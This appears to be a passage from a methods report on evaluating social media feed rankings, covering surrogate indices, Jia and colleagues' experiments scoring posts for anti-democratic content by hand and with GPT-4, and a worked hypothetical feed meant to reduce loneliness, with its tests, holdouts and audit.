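The surrogate index method has worked when the early and later measures are of the same kind. Athey and colleagues used outcomes from the first six quarters of a California job-training programme to estimate its effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than if they had waited for the full nine years of data. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after the first month of data, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Using early revenue alone to decide whom to target did not detectably beat existing practice.

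Bernard and colleagues tried the method on nine development programmes whose outcomes researchers had followed for 5 to 20 years. It underestimated positive effects by 0.05 SD on average, although its standard errors were about half as large. An error that size may be tolerable for a programme with a large effect, but it could equal the total effect of a feed team's work over a year.

A platform could instead use its own past experiments to learn how the early measures relate to the later outcome. Most workshop participants preferred this to using ordinary records. The platform would need at least as many long experiments as the index has early measures, and few platforms have enough relevant ones. Chance can also create false links. If one group happens to contain more cheerful people, it will do better on both the early and later measures, even if the product affected neither. The platform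 can avoid this by splitting each experiment's users at random, then measuring the early effect in one half and the later effect in the other.

According to Sigerson and colleagues, the best simple surrogate is often an early measurement of the outcome itself. That works for daily activity, which platforms record for everyone, but an early measurement of loneliness would usually be too noisy to show the effect of one launch.

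### Scoring posts instead of people

A ranker can use a scale's questions to assess posts, even if no one's score on the scale changes. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) does this with a political science scale of anti-democratic attitudes. The scale has eight parts, including dislike of the other party, support for partisan violence and distrust of people in general.

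Jia and colleagues first turned each part into a rule for rating posts from 1 to 3. For dislike of the other party, they checked whether a post called partisans names and whether it was emotional or exaggerated. A post scored 1 if it had neither feature, 2 if it had one, and 3 if it had both. They added up the eight ratings to give each post a total between 8 and 24, and the ranker put the posts with the highest totals last.

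Two researchers rated 405 Facebook posts by hand. In the first experiment, 1,380 American partisans each saw one of six feeds of 60 political posts, or no feed, and then rated the other party from 0 to 100. Animosity is 100 minus that rating. The table compares participants' animosity with that of the people whose feed put the most popular posts first.

| Feed | Difference in animosity from the popularity-ranked feed |
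|---|---|
| Anti-democratic posts last | −5.0 points |
| Anti-democratic posts replaced | −4.5 |
| Anti-democratic posts behind a warning | −3.2, not significant |
| Newest posts first | −4.8 |
| Balanced between the parties | −1.0, not significant |
| No feed | −8.1 |

The new ranking reduced animosity by 0.25 SD without making people less satisfied with the feed. But showing the newest posts first worked just as well, and people who saw no political posts had the lowest animosity. The experiment is therefore better evidence that ranking political posts by popularity does harm than that using the scale improves on a chronological feed.

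Jia and colleagues then gave the rating rules to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Its totals for 200 new posts correlated with the human raters' totals at 0.75. In a final experiment with 558 people, the feed ranked by GPT-4 reduced animosity by 0.25 SD, about as much as the hand-ranked feed.

Participants' own support for undemocratic practices did not change in the first experiment, although it was one of the scale's eight parts. This limits what the team can claim about people, but it doesn't disqualify the ranker, which used the scale to describe posts. Each experiment also lasted one session and used only political posts, which make up an estimated 2% of posts on Facebook and 6% on Twitter, according to Jia and colleagues. When Piccardi and colleagues later moved similar posts down people's own feeds on X for a week, the effect they measured afterwards was less than half as large.

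The approach is riskier for well-being. *Beyond Likes* (2025) includes instructions for a language model to assess how far a post reflects satisfaction with life. Reading less hostility can plausibly make people less hostile, but reading about other people's satisfaction could make them less satisfied with their own lives. The team has to find out which way the effect goes before it uses the score to rank posts. Jia and colleagues advise companies to test a small, hand-rated feed before automating anything.

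### A feed meant to reduce loneliness

Suppose a social media company wants its feed to make people less lonely. It expects posts that invite a reply to start exchanges between friends, and expects some of those exchanges to lead to more contact and less loneliness. It assigns a measure to each kind of decision:

| Decision | Measure | What the team does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking each post | Predicted answer to "Did this post make you want to get in touch with someone you know?" | Moves posts with high predictions up |
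| Launch test, two weeks | Worthwhile exchanges in the last session; feeling left out in the past week | Launches if exchanges rise and feeling left out does not |
| Holdout, one year | Loneliness scale | Checks whether the launches worked together |
| Audit, after several years | Life satisfaction and time spent with others in person | Looks for harm |

Before building the ranker, the team has people rate a few hundred posts by hand and tests the resulting feed on volunteers. The team finds that party photos make people want to get in touch but also make those who weren't invited feel left out, so it excludes photos of events from the boost and adds the question about feeling left out to every launch test.

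The first new ranking raises reports of worthwhile exchanges by 0.08 SD, which the team needs about 2,450 people per group to detect without a baseline survey. If loneliness falls by 0.01 SD, the team would need about 80,000 people per group to detect it, even with a baseline survey and a correlation of 0.70 between baseline and follow-up scores. So the team judges rankings by reports of worthwhile exchanges and uses the surrogate index only to choose which ideas to test next.

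After a year, the team has launched 12 changes, which the index predicts have together lowered loneliness by 0.06 SD. To detect even half that effect, the team needs about 4,450 people in the holdout to complete both surveys, if the comparison group is much larger. Only a fifth of people do, so it has kept about 22,000 users on the old feed. Loneliness is 0.03 SD lower with the new feed, with a 95% interval from 0.009 to 0.051. This is half the predicted reduction, so the team halves the index's predictions for the following year.

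The holdout may understate the benefit, because people on the new feed also write to friends on the old one. The next holdout therefore keeps whole groups of friends on the old feed.

The team also separately analyses the loneliest fifth of users, as identified in the first survey. If the whole benefit went to them, their loneliness fell by 0.15 SD. The holdout contains about 890 of these users, and about 350 would be enough to detect a fall of that size.

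For the audit, the company asks outside researchers to compare life satisfaction between people who have had the new feed for several years and people who have not. At a correlation of 0.66, the six-year figure from Leipzig, about 3,540 people per group would be enough to rule out a loss of 0.05 SD if there is no loss. The company never trains on these answers. Suppose the audit finds that users write to each other more and report less loneliness, but spend fewer evenings with other people and are less satisfied with their lives. The company should then stop promoting exchanges, even though every earlier measure improved.
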